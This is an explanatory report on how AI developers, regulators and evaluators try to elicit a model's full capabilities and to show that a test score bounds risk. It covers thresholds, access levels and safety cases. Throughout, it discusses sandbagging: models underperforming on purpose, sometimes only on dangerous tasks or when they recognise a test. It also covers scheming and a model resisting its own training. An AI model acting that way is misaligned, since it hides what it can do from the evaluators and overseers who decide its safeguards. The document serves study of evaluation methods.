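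By the time of the Astra system card, OpenAI was publishing numerical thresholds for its biology tests, which answers part of METR's complaint. OpenAI called setting thresholds for the Critical tests "difficult" and drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. But the thresholds are only indicative, and counting how many a model has passed doesn't reproduce OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI placed o3 below High in 2025 and treated Astra as High in 2026, though each had passed three of four biology baselines, all but ProtocolQA. The sets of tests differed, and o3 would have failed one of the newer ones, so the decisions may be consistent, but an outsider can't derive them from the published numbers.

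OpenAI appears to have kept both verdicts through December 2026. It revised the Astra system card in September but left the Critical rating in place. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a variant for approved security professionals, Critical in cybersecurity, although Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that this model did not defeat fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests either. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not confident, partly because it might recognise tests and sandbag.

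Review of such decisions remains largely internal. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group may review them and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In 2025, METR suggested a compromise in which developers could update their thresholds as tests change, provided they show the new thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the evaluation. Reviewers could then check that a company had not moved the threshold after seeing the score, but they would still have to judge whether it had tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities.

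## What company policies, the EU code and evaluation institutes require

Reviewers need to know how much effort is enough before they can judge whether a company has adequately elicited a model's capabilities. Anthropic, the European Union and several government institutes have written requirements or advice on this. Anthropic's first policy set a percentage, but it applied to computation, not the model's maximum capability.

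### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has gone through nine versions since September 2023. According to the changelog in version 3.4 (2026), the early method included spending 1% of compute, presumably training compute, on elicitation. It also included a sixfold buffer between current models and a danger threshold.

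A company can easily show from its records that it spent 1% of a model's training cost on elicitation. But the rule ties the effort to the cost of the model rather than to the people who might misuse it. Testers would spend $1 million on a model that cost $100 million to train, but only $100,000 on a later model that had the same abilities and cost $10 million, although the same attackers would be interested in it. The survey by Davidson and colleagues suggests that 1% would usually have paid for a single round of fine-tuning, but not for a long search through combinations of methods.

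The buffer was probably a multiple of training computation, since Anthropic measures progress between models that way. If so, the gain from a single good technique that testers missed could have exceeded the buffer, because some of the improvements in the same survey were equivalent to a larger multiple.

Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. It explained that specific methods become outdated and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. From then on, testers had to match the effort they expected from potential attackers and estimate informally how further research would change the results.

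Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, sets out this rule in detail. Testers had to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. They had to assume that attackers might get past the safeguards or steal the weights, so they tested versions without safety training. They also had to consider what scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting might add. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse.

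Anthropic judged the model against an absolute level of capability. It had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless "widely accessible" techniques advanced surprisingly fast. These were techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold, so a careless test that left the question open should have led to stricter safeguards. However, the chief executive and one other officer decided whether the evidence was good enough.

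Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has no rule on elicitation. It describes dangerous levels of capability and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each one. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months.

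Anthropic may still elicit its models' capabilities as thoroughly as before, but outsiders can no longer compare its work with a written minimum. External reviewers can partly make up for this, because Anthropic asks them to assess the reasoning in a Risk Report and wants reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead. Such a review is compulsory only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests one.

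### Matching an attacker's resources

A single model may need several sets of test conditions because different threats involve different kinds of attackers. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic is concerned about people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it describes a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities.

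Suppose a team of the second kind has $3 million and one year. Five members have recent doctorates in biology. A sixth is an engineer who can use published software for fine-tuning and scaffolding but doesn't invent new methods. They have stolen the model's weights and set aside $700,000 to run it, and their project has 70 difficult steps. Testers can derive the test conditions from these resources:

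| What the attackers have | What the test should include |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | A version that doesn't refuse, with fine-tuning allowed |
| One engineer with published software | The best published scaffolds and training methods |
| Five biologists, each writing five demonstrations a day for 20 days | 500 demonstrations written by experts |
| $700,000, at $100 per attempt | 7,000 attempts, or 100 for each step |

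If the attackers could only use the public product, testers would leave the safeguards on and would fine-tune the model only if the company sold fine-tuning as a service.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required testers to use only enough resources to extrapolate to what an attacker could achieve, so they didn't have to spend $700,000 themselves. Suppose they make ten attempts at one test task for each of the 70 steps, at a total cost of $70,000, and seven of the 700 attempts succeed, a rate of 1%. If all the steps are equally hard and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at a step has a 63% chance of at least one success.

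Suppose the testers consider the model dangerous if that chance is at least 80%. The model seems to be below this threshold, but seven successes in 700 attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, which would make the chance 87%. The testers should therefore report that they cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

Even if the true rate is exactly 1%, the result soon becomes outdated. The table shows what happens if attempts become half as expensive, if somebody publishes a scaffold that doubles the success rate, or both.

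| Situation | Attempts per step | Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the test | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| Attempts cost half as much | 200 | 1% | 87% |
| Better public scaffold | 100 | 2% | 87% |
| Both | 200 | 2% | 98% |

Either change alone takes the same model past the threshold.

The attackers also need time to recognise a success. If a biologist needs half an hour to check an answer, checking 7,000 answers takes 3,500 hours and checking 14,000 takes 7,000 hours. Five people work roughly 8,000 hours a year, and these five also have laboratory work. Beyond this point, cheaper attempts hardly help unless the team can automate the checking. Testers who match only the attackers' computing budget would miss this limit, and would not notice that a new tool for checking answers could help the attackers more than a cheaper model.

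In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic accounted for test results becoming outdated by treating six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods as a reason for a new comprehensive assessment. It used calendar time because it had no way to measure the progress itself. It also allowed some margin for the possibility that someone would steal a model in the months after testing and improve it. If a new test gives a worse result, a company can add safeguards to a model it controls but not to a stolen copy.

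### The EU code and outside evaluators' access

The European Commission published the final version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. Internal validity means roughly that a score reflects the model's performance and not a fault in the test. Reproducibility means that another team can repeat the result.

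External validity, meaning that results carry over to real conditions, is the most relevant to elicitation. If testers give a model weaker tools than its users will, its score poorly predicts what those users can achieve.

Companies that sign the code must also give outside evaluation teams "appropriate" access, information and time, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains. "Appropriate" can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code doesn't define what these terms mean in practice. For most evaluations, at least 20 business days is an appropriate length of time.

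A requirement to follow the state of the art becomes stricter as methods improve, so it doesn't become outdated, unlike a requirement to use a fixed amount of computation. But it measures a team against other evaluators' methods, so if the best known method brings out only half of a model's ability, the team can meet the requirement and still miss the other half.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. The last column of the table adds methods that each depth makes possible, taken from the experiments on locked models and inference budgets.

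| Access | What evaluators can do | Methods this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model and read its answers, sometimes also its reasoning. The company may supply a helpful-only version or switch off its filters. | Prompting, scaffolds, repeated attempts |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on their own data, and see the probabilities of its answers and some of its internal activations | Fine-tuning on demonstrations |
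| White-box | Also change the activations and choose what the training optimises | Setting activations to an honest value |

An evaluator with black-box access cannot use fine-tuning, which worked best on many of the locked models. Such an evaluator cannot match attackers who steal the weights and fine-tune them, however much time the company allows. This is an even greater problem for a model with public weights.

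Seeing a model's output probabilities helps when successes are rare. If a model gives the right one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts will probably see no successes. If the evaluator can see the probability of that word, a single query is enough to find the rate.

Information from the company can save evaluators from repeating its work. At most, the company would show them how it builds its own scaffolds and share its complete test reports and transcripts, but it might give them only a yes-or-no statement about its internal results. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Such a statement can reassure evaluators that they haven't missed a large gain, but if they have missed one, they can't learn from the statement how to achieve it.

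Evaluators often have much less than 20 business days. Outside teams had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, when Anthropic's policy allowed about a month for a comprehensive assessment. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build task-specific scaffolds or rerun failed tests. A longer period can delay a release. The company may also change the model in the meantime, so that evaluators test a different version from the one it releases.

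Companies have reasons to limit access. An evaluator can work out parts of a model's design from its answer probabilities, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks. Evaluators could fine-tune or inspect a model through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work at the company's offices. Some techniques for protecting secrets during such work are still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

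The researchers suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large jumps in capability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They believe these levels correspond to the code's best practice, state of the art and more innovative methods, respectively. Under their interpretation, a company could follow best practice without letting any outsider fine-tune its model.

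### Elicitation to a relevant level

In July 2026, the International Network, whose members include Britain, Japan and the United States, published guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. The Network defines elicitation as bringing out a model's capabilities to a level relevant to what evaluators want to measure, which isn't always the upper bound.

Someone assessing how well a model could help a hacker may need to measure the model's best performance, while a shop choosing a customer-service assistant needs to know how a model performs with ordinary prompts. The shop still has to do some elicitation, because a badly worded prompt can make a model look worse than it would in normal use.

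The purpose of a test also determines how far evaluators should standardise it. They should always score every model's answers the same way, but they don't always have to use the same prompts. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and then evaluators learn little from it about the second model's ability. To compare how well models work with a particular prompt, they should use that prompt for every model.

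This approach suits many kinds of evaluation, but the word "relevant" can be abused. A company could choose ordinary use as its objective, do little elicitation and present the low score as evidence that its model is safe. The Network offers some protection against this by advising evaluators to state what they are measuring before they start, and to record every setting they tried and why they kept or rejected it. A reader can then see that a test of ordinary use doesn't support a claim about determined attackers.

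AISI belongs to one of the Network's members but sets a more demanding aim for its own work. It wants to evaluate models at the upper limit of their abilities because it tests for serious risks. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and its checklist tells researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that could help. They also report methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. No team can try every prompt, so researchers must decide when they have done enough.

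The Network also builds on NIST AI 800-2, a 2026 draft from the US standards agency. NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation", a term that fits the shop's evaluation as well as a search for hidden dangers. The Network adds more specific advice on elicitation for outside evaluators. It leaves problems specific to agents, such as scaffold design, mainly to other guidance, including METR's protocol.

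The table gives the key words of each rule and classifies it.

| Rule | Key words | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early method | "1% of compute for elicitation" | Effort, with a fixed safety margin |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" | Mixed: an attacker's effort and an absolute threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "a strong argument" | Absolute, with no stated effort |
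| EU code on outside evaluations, as described by Charnock and colleagues | "appropriate" access, at least 20 business days | Effort |
| International Network | "a level relevant to the evaluation objective" | Depends on the purpose |
| AISI | "the upper limit of their abilities" | Effort, aimed at the maximum |

None of these sets a relative standard. AISI comes closest, since it aims at the maximum, but it doesn't say what fraction would be enough.

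### Why testers keep separate items for the final score

Elicitation can also make a score too high. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, whatever the prompt. An evaluator tries 20 prompts on all 100 questions and reports the best result. The scores will vary by luck by about 5 points around 50%, and the best of the 20 will average about 59%. With 1,000 prompts, which a program can easily generate, the best will average about 66%. On new questions, the best-scoring prompt will average 50%.

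These figures assume that results for different prompts are independent. Similar prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the real effect is often smaller.

To avoid this, the International Network recommends dividing a test into three parts with no items in common:

- An exploratory set of about two to five items, which evaluators use to try things out by hand and read the model's answers.
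- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, on which they compare prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30% of the items, which they use only for the final score.

The Network calls tuning on the final items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The blue team in the sandbagging game did something similar when it chose among its trained models.

An inflated score can mislead evaluators even in a test for danger, where it errs on the side of caution. Evaluators who see a score rise from 50% to 59% may think they have found a good method and stop looking for a better one. They may also wrongly conclude that a model has passed a threshold, or that it is better than a model on which they tried fewer prompts.

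The split leaves fewer items for the final score. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 3 for exploration, 75 for tuning and 22 for the final score. If the model answers 7 of the 22 correctly, it scores 32%, with a margin of error of nearly 20 points in either direction. The evaluator then can't rule out that the model reaches a 50% threshold, even before allowing for an elicitation gap. With 200 final questions, the margin would be at most 7 points. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a large test doesn't need to use most of its items for tuning.

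Evaluators may still have to intervene after seeing final results. METR's guidelines let them fix spurious failures in the final test and rerun the task, and the Network also accepts reruns after a bug. Repairing a broken tool is reasonable, but looking for faults only in failed runs biases the score upwards. Evaluators can reduce this bias by also checking successful runs for errors, such as answers the model found on the internet.

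A model can also score low because of how its provider runs it. Some providers may run the same model with a shorter context or less precise weights, and the drop in performance is hard to see in an average score. The Network suggests comparing results on the exploratory items with the developer's published scores, and investigating any large difference before the full test.

### How published studies report their elicitation

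Academic papers rarely give enough detail for readers to judge the elicitation. *Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026 and revised in September, examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. A language model extracted the information from the papers, and two people coded a sample by hand to check it. The researchers could analyse the full text of about a quarter of the papers.

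| What the paper states | Share of papers (full text) |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, for models that have this setting | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

Only 2.2% of papers on reasoning models state in the abstract, which is all that many readers see, whether reasoning was on. Yet about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. The share of papers that state every relevant setting has risen slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

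A missing detail doesn't prove that the elicitation was poor. Some researchers may have used good settings without mentioning them, and the audit did not repeat any of the tests. But if a paper reports a failure without these details, readers can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or had its reasoning switched off.

The audit also illustrates how small losses can add up. If a test brings out 95% of what is possible on each of nine settings, such as reasoning, tools and prompting, and the losses multiply, the result is

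0.95⁹ ≈ 63%

of the best score. At 90% per setting, 39% remains. The researchers applied the same idea to SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and estimated that nine downgrades would reduce a score of 80.8% to 9.9%. This second example is much less certain. They based only three of the nine steps on direct comparisons, and in each of those the model changed as well as the setting. Losses may also overlap, since a model that can reason for longer may need less help from a scaffold.

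To improve reporting, the researchers propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, including the exact model, the date, the reasoning mode and the tools. They want journals to enforce the checklist, and funders to require it for grants and help pay for access to current models. With these details, another team could repeat a test with a stronger set-up and see how much the first test missed.

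## An argument that a test result is an upper bound

Publishing every setting of a test lets other people repeat it, but doesn't show that a low score is an upper bound. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay for Redwood Research, Josh Clymer works out what else testers would have to show. He defines a capability evaluation as a test that produces an upper bound on the score a particular model will get on some measure of risk in a particular setting. A test that yields only the best score so far doesn't meet this definition.

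Such an evaluation has four steps. Suppose a company worries that its coding model might plant security flaws in the company's own software:

1. Choose a measure of risk, such as the number of flaws planted per month.
2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or includes easier parts of it, such as planting a flaw in a practice program.
3. Use elicitation to find an upper bound on the model's performance on the proxy task.
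4. Estimate from this result a bound on the original measure.

Most of the essay is about when step 3 succeeds.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

A model can do more harm in use than its test score indicates, because a person may get more out of it than the testers did, or something in the real situation may bring out an ability that stayed hidden in the test. Clymer calls covering the first case "human-bounding" elicitation and covering the second "generalization-bounding" elicitation. Both use much the same techniques, and in both, testers replace something they can't observe with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

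A company's test result can be an upper bound on what attackers could do with a model without reaching the model's maximum. Suppose the model could score 60% on a test at its best, the attackers the company is worried about would get 30% out of it, and the company's own team gets 35%. Then 35% is a valid upper bound on what those attackers can do.

For human attackers, the stand-in is a team of testers, and the argument depends on the team being more capable than the people it represents. In Clymer's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The team probably has more people and more skill, and it can read the same published research on scaffolds and fine-tuning. But it could not stand in for all machine learning researchers, so the bound expires as methods improve. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can repeat the test periodically and respond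 to a worse result. If the weights are public, the company has to forecast the improvements instead.

Bounding the model's own behaviour is harder. The stand-in must be a version of the same model that performs at least as well in the test as the original would in use, and testers cannot check this by comparing skills and staff numbers. Clymer gives one argument for when testers only prompt a helpful-only model and another for when they fine-tune on the dangerous task itself.

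### Prompting a helpful-only model

The argument for prompting has three premises:

- Testers have listed every plausible way in which the model might underperform.
- Helpful-only training has removed most of these behaviours.
- The remaining ones are unlikely.

Clymer lists three reasons a model might underperform: sandbagging, a leftover aversion to causing harm, and imitation of people, where a model answers as a person would instead of working out the best approach. He doesn't claim the list is complete. For example, it leaves out misreading the question, which small models seem to have done in Hu and Frank's experiments. If testers overlook a cause of underperformance, their results may give no sign of it.

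Whether the premise about helpful-only training holds depends on how many tasks a behaviour affects. An aversion to harm will probably show up during training if developers include some dangerous tasks, and training can then remove it. A model that sandbags might do so only on the few tasks that matter most, and training on other requests would not change that. In AISI's auditing game, for example, anti-refusal training did not improve the score of the model that sandbagged only on hacking exercises.

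Testers who rely on prompting therefore need separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. Clymer suggests three kinds. The first is evidence that the model can't think of sandbagging. Most people would see at once why they should hold back if a prison warden asked them to try to escape "so I can see how clever you are", but Clymer thought that the models available when he wrote could barely reason this way. Testers can no longer use this evidence for the strongest models, since GPT-6 Astra could sandbag covertly when OpenAI told it to.

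Testers can also check whether a model falls below the trend set by earlier, smaller models, though many abilities don't follow a smooth trend. Finally, they can look at which tasks it fails, because models usually do better on easy problems than hard ones, and deliberate failures may break this pattern. But one of the sandbagging models in the auditing game made the same mistakes a weaker model would make. For an unfamiliar ability, nobody knows what pattern to expect.

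These checks are more useful together. A model that sandbags on a few tasks may produce results that look odd next to the rest, while one that sandbags on many gives engineers who are trying to improve it more chances to remove the behaviour by accident.

### Fine-tuning on the dangerous task

Testers who can't show that sandbagging is unlikely can try to remove it. They fine-tune the model on some of the dangerous tasks, the training set, and measure its performance on others, the test set. Clymer's argument for this method also has three premises: the underperformance occurs during training, the training signal penalizes it, and training removes what the signal penalizes.

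**The training set includes tasks the model sandbags on.** If testers randomly split a large collection of tasks into training and test sets, any sandbagging in the test set will probably occur in the training set too. Tests of dangerous abilities often have too few tasks for this. Suppose testers split ten tasks into two sets of five. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task ends up in the test set and is therefore missing from training. If the model sandbags on three, the chance that all three end up in the test set is only 8%.

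Testers may also make the training and test sets different on purpose, to reduce the risk that the model learns the dangerous task during training. But this increases the risk that the model sandbags only on the test set.

A model may also be able to tell its own writing from a person's. During fine-tuning on demonstrations it continues text that a person wrote, but in the test it continues its own, so it could imitate the demonstrations well and still underperform in the test. Testers can mix human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, or suspect underperformance if the model predicts good answers much better than it writes them.

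The argument assumes that training penalises underperformance. Training on human demonstrations can cap performance at human level. If the demonstrations would score 60% and the model could score 80%, a model that holds back to 60% matches its training examples perfectly, so training doesn't push it higher. Reinforcement learning avoids this only if the graders can recognise answers better than their own.

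Clymer thinks that concentrated effort may delay this problem, because a person can spend a week constructing or judging what a model produces in five minutes. But a model that is worse than people overall can still be better in particular respects. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent that learned to work like the experts might lose that advantage. Reinforcement learning can discover such strategies, but when there are very many possible strategies, it may never try the best one and so can't reinforce it.

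**Training removes behavior that the training signal penalizes.** The argument for this premise is that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse", which developers can teach with very few examples. Clymer adds that if the test closely resembles real use, little information distinguishes the situation where the model underperforms from the one where it doesn't, so a little training should make it perform equally well in both. That is plausible for an ability the model already has, and it fits the results on password-locked models, many of which needed only one demonstration to unlock.

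Several things could still go wrong:

- Experts' demonstrations are expensive, and testers may have too few.
- Rare sandbagging may survive because it hardly affects the average. If a model gives up on one task in 1,000, correcting this raises its score by at most 0.1 points, but that task may be the one that matters.
- A future model might learn from a month of experience in use, an ability that short training runs cannot bring out.
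- Under reinforcement learning, a model could avoid promising strategies so that training never rewards them. People can suggest strategies and check that the model carries them out, which works as long as people can think of them.

Clymer also considers a model that interferes with its own training to keep its goals unchanged. He doubts this would work and expects it to require very advanced abilities.

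He regards experiments on models with a known hidden ability as the strongest evidence that elicitation works. They support the argument by induction, because a procedure that recovered the ability in the experiments will probably also work in a similar new case. But he cautions that, as with password-locked models, an artificial cause of underperformance may differ from a natural one, and no experiment can test for ability above the highest score anyone has observed. He adds that a capable model might sandbag in the experiment itself.

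Clymer has a partial answer to the problem of artificial causes. His argument from simplicity predicts that the cause of underperformance shouldn't matter much. If researchers try several very different causes and training removes them all, the prediction gains support, and it matters less whether any one experiment is realistic.

### Close enough to be conservative

Training doesn't have to remove all underperformance. Clymer asks only that the estimate be "close enough" to the model's true performance in use that the evaluation result is likely to be conservative, and he allows a safety margin for the remaining underperformance. This is an absolute standard, though "close enough" may sound like a fraction of the maximum. The estimate plus the margin must cover what the model will do, and the total must stay below the level of danger.

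A higher fraction doesn't guarantee a conservative estimate. Suppose testers add 8 points to the measured score to get an upper bound. If they measure 40 and the model's true performance in use is 46, they have elicited 87% of it, and their bound of 48 is conservative. If they measure 90 and the true figure is 99, they have elicited 91%, but their bound of 98 is too low.

To choose the margin for an absolute standard, testers need to know how far a measurement might fall short of the maximum. They would need the same knowledge to guarantee a fraction f and use the bound E/f. With an absolute standard, though, they can accept a rough answer when the model is far from the threshold. Clymer thinks companies can use simplifying approximations for now if they explain them clearly and have good reasons for them.

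### Bad luck and bad methods

A low score can be misleading because the testers were unlucky or because their method was poor. Statistics can bound only the effect of bad luck. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 300 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^300.

A model with a 1% success rate has a 4.9% probability of failing all of 300 independent runs, so after 300 runs without a success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. After 3,000 runs without a success, the limit would be about 0.1%.

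This limit applies only to the procedure tested, with its particular prompts, tools and budget, and not to a better one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% with one attempt at each and 100% with several.

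If the original 5% had come from 15 successes in 300 independent runs, the 95% upper limit would have been about 8%. With 150 successes in 3,000 runs, it would have been below 6%. The larger sample would have made the testers more confident in a bound that was more than 60 percentage points too low for anyone with the better scaffold.

Testers could instead spend their 300 runs on ten different procedures, with 30 runs each. If none succeeds, the upper limit for each procedure rises to about 9.5%, but they have searched more widely. This is better if they worry more about missing a good method than about missing a rare success.

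A clear report would state the two uncertainties separately. It might give a success rate below 1% for the tested procedure, with 95% confidence, and a 20% chance that a realistic attacker has a procedure that does better. More runs of the tested procedure would not change the 20%. To reduce it, the company would need new methods or another team.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between the probability stated in a claim and confidence in the argument for that claim. They compare this to a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20. The 95% success rate describes the forecaster's method. Similarly, the claim that "the chance of a successful attack is below 1%" may be precise but have a weak argument behind it.

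### Safety cases that rely on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability case argues that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards, so it needs an upper bound on ability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, published a template for hacking, with co-authors from AISI. It breaks the overall claim down step by step:

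1. The model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
2. It therefore must not help in any of several scenarios, such as a person without expertise looking for flaws in the software of critical infrastructure.
3. For each scenario, hacking exercises serve as proxy tasks, with a threshold based on how well more skilled people do.
4. The model scored below the threshold, and the testers did not under-elicit it.

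Testers should start with the scenarios that require the least skill. If the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. But nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so the template relies on watching for them after release.

The claim about elicitation requires that testers put in enough effort and that the model did not sandbag. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker in the scenario. At the most demanding level, testers improve prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. This standard is based on effort, although the argument it supports is about an absolute level of capability. Like any standard that relies on results levelling off, it has a weakness, since a method that has stopped improving may still be the wrong one.

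Goemans and colleagues list the ways the claim could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. People who discover a better technique may keep it secret. A government may have a private collection of software flaws that makes better training data than the testers have. In both cases, the template's remedy is to set the threshold low enough that some improvement after the test would still be harmless. The template also depends on the assumption, for which it offers no evidence, that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important causes of under-elicitation. Clymer's list of underperformance behaviours has the same gap.

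Google DeepMind published an inability case for a different danger, that Gemini 2.5 Pro might cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind argues that a model would need both stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests show Gemini lacks them. If both are necessary, a low enough upper bound on either one is enough to show inability.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes about four person-months of work on this argument by six outside reviewers. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in use. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, and it was unclear whether the model in use would have tools or accumulated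 information that it lacked in the tests.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and nobody had hidden anything. If stealth isn't necessary, even a perfect upper bound on a model's capability for stealth doesn't show that the model is safe.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI (2025)* uses a similar structure for manipulation. A direct argument relies on tests of whether the model can manipulate people, and an indirect one relies on tests of whether it lacks a skill that manipulation requires, such as strategic planning. Realistic direct tests need human participants, so 300 runs are much harder to arrange than in a hacking exercise. The paper also states that such tests assume the model is doing its best.

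An argument may be unconvincing even when each of its premises is fairly convincing. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the hacking template with seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 95%. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only 48%. These figures assume that the components are independent.

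The same arithmetic applies to the argument for fine-tuning. If testers are 90% confident in each of its three premises, they can be 73% confident in all of them together. A second line of argument helps. If they are also 70% confident, on independent grounds, that the model isn't sandbagging in the first place, the chance that at least one of the two arguments holds is

1 − 0.27 × 0.30 ≈ 92%.

In practice the two arguments may fail together, for example if the model is more capable than the testers believe.

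*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions (2026)* reworks DeepMind's case to depend mainly on safeguards rather than inability, because many defeaters would be fatal to a case that relied on inability alone. It lists several defeaters as still open. For example, a model might use strategies that have no human counterpart, or tools and memory might give it abilities that the tested version lacked.

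### Can failures ever add up to an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that evaluations rest on many assumptions that nobody can currently justify well. These include the assumptions that testers have thought of every route to harm, chosen proxy tasks that a dangerous model could not fail, and elicited the model's abilities adequately. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make companies publish and defend these assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

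They think companies may be able to justify the assumption about elicitation in the case of misuse, if testers have better access than attackers. They see no way to justify it for a model acting on its own, because testers would have to get close to the model's "true limit". Clymer's definition is less demanding, since it covers only what the model will do in a particular setting. But if the model can decide when to use an ability, testers can't assume it will hold back in use just because it held back in the test. The bound must then cover nearly everything the model could do in that setting, which makes Clymer's definition almost as demanding as the other standard.

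A more basic objection is that elicitation can show only that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one, because after 1,000 prompts fail, countless others remain untried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. A model might even learn a missing skill from material it reads during the task. OpenAI accepted that its tests of Astra established lower bounds, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes a framework, apparently also OpenAI's, that applies the same point to any one-time elicitation.

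The objection is correct about a score on its own, but Clymer's argument adds premises about the people who will use the model and about how training works, which can support a conclusion that the score can't. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that testers could in principle assess misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Developers can give testers this advantage by letting them fine-tune a helpful-only model while attackers have access only to the public product, though the advantage disappears if someone steals the weights.

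A failed test is evidence, though not proof, that a model lacks an ability, and better elicitation makes that evidence stronger. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model can reach a dangerous level. If a model with that ability would show it in nine tests out of ten, one failed test lowers the chance to 4%. If it would show it in only half of them, the chance falls to 18%.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, thinks evaluators can set a probabilistic upper bound on a model's abilities, though he doesn't expect anyone to prove a strict bound that holds under every future elicitation technique. Evaluators would predict a range of likely abilities and agree to treat the model differently if, for example, the 95% upper limit of that range crossed a threshold. They would record how much money, labour and computation they had used on elicitation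 and predict what ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much would achieve.

Suppose evaluators have records for 40 earlier models, and in 39 cases the score rose by no more than 9 points in the year after the test. If a new model is comparable to those 40, there is about a 95% chance that its score will rise by no more than 9 points. If precautions are required at a threshold of 50, a model that scores 37 doesn't need them because its upper limit is 46, but a model that scores 43 does because its upper limit is 52.

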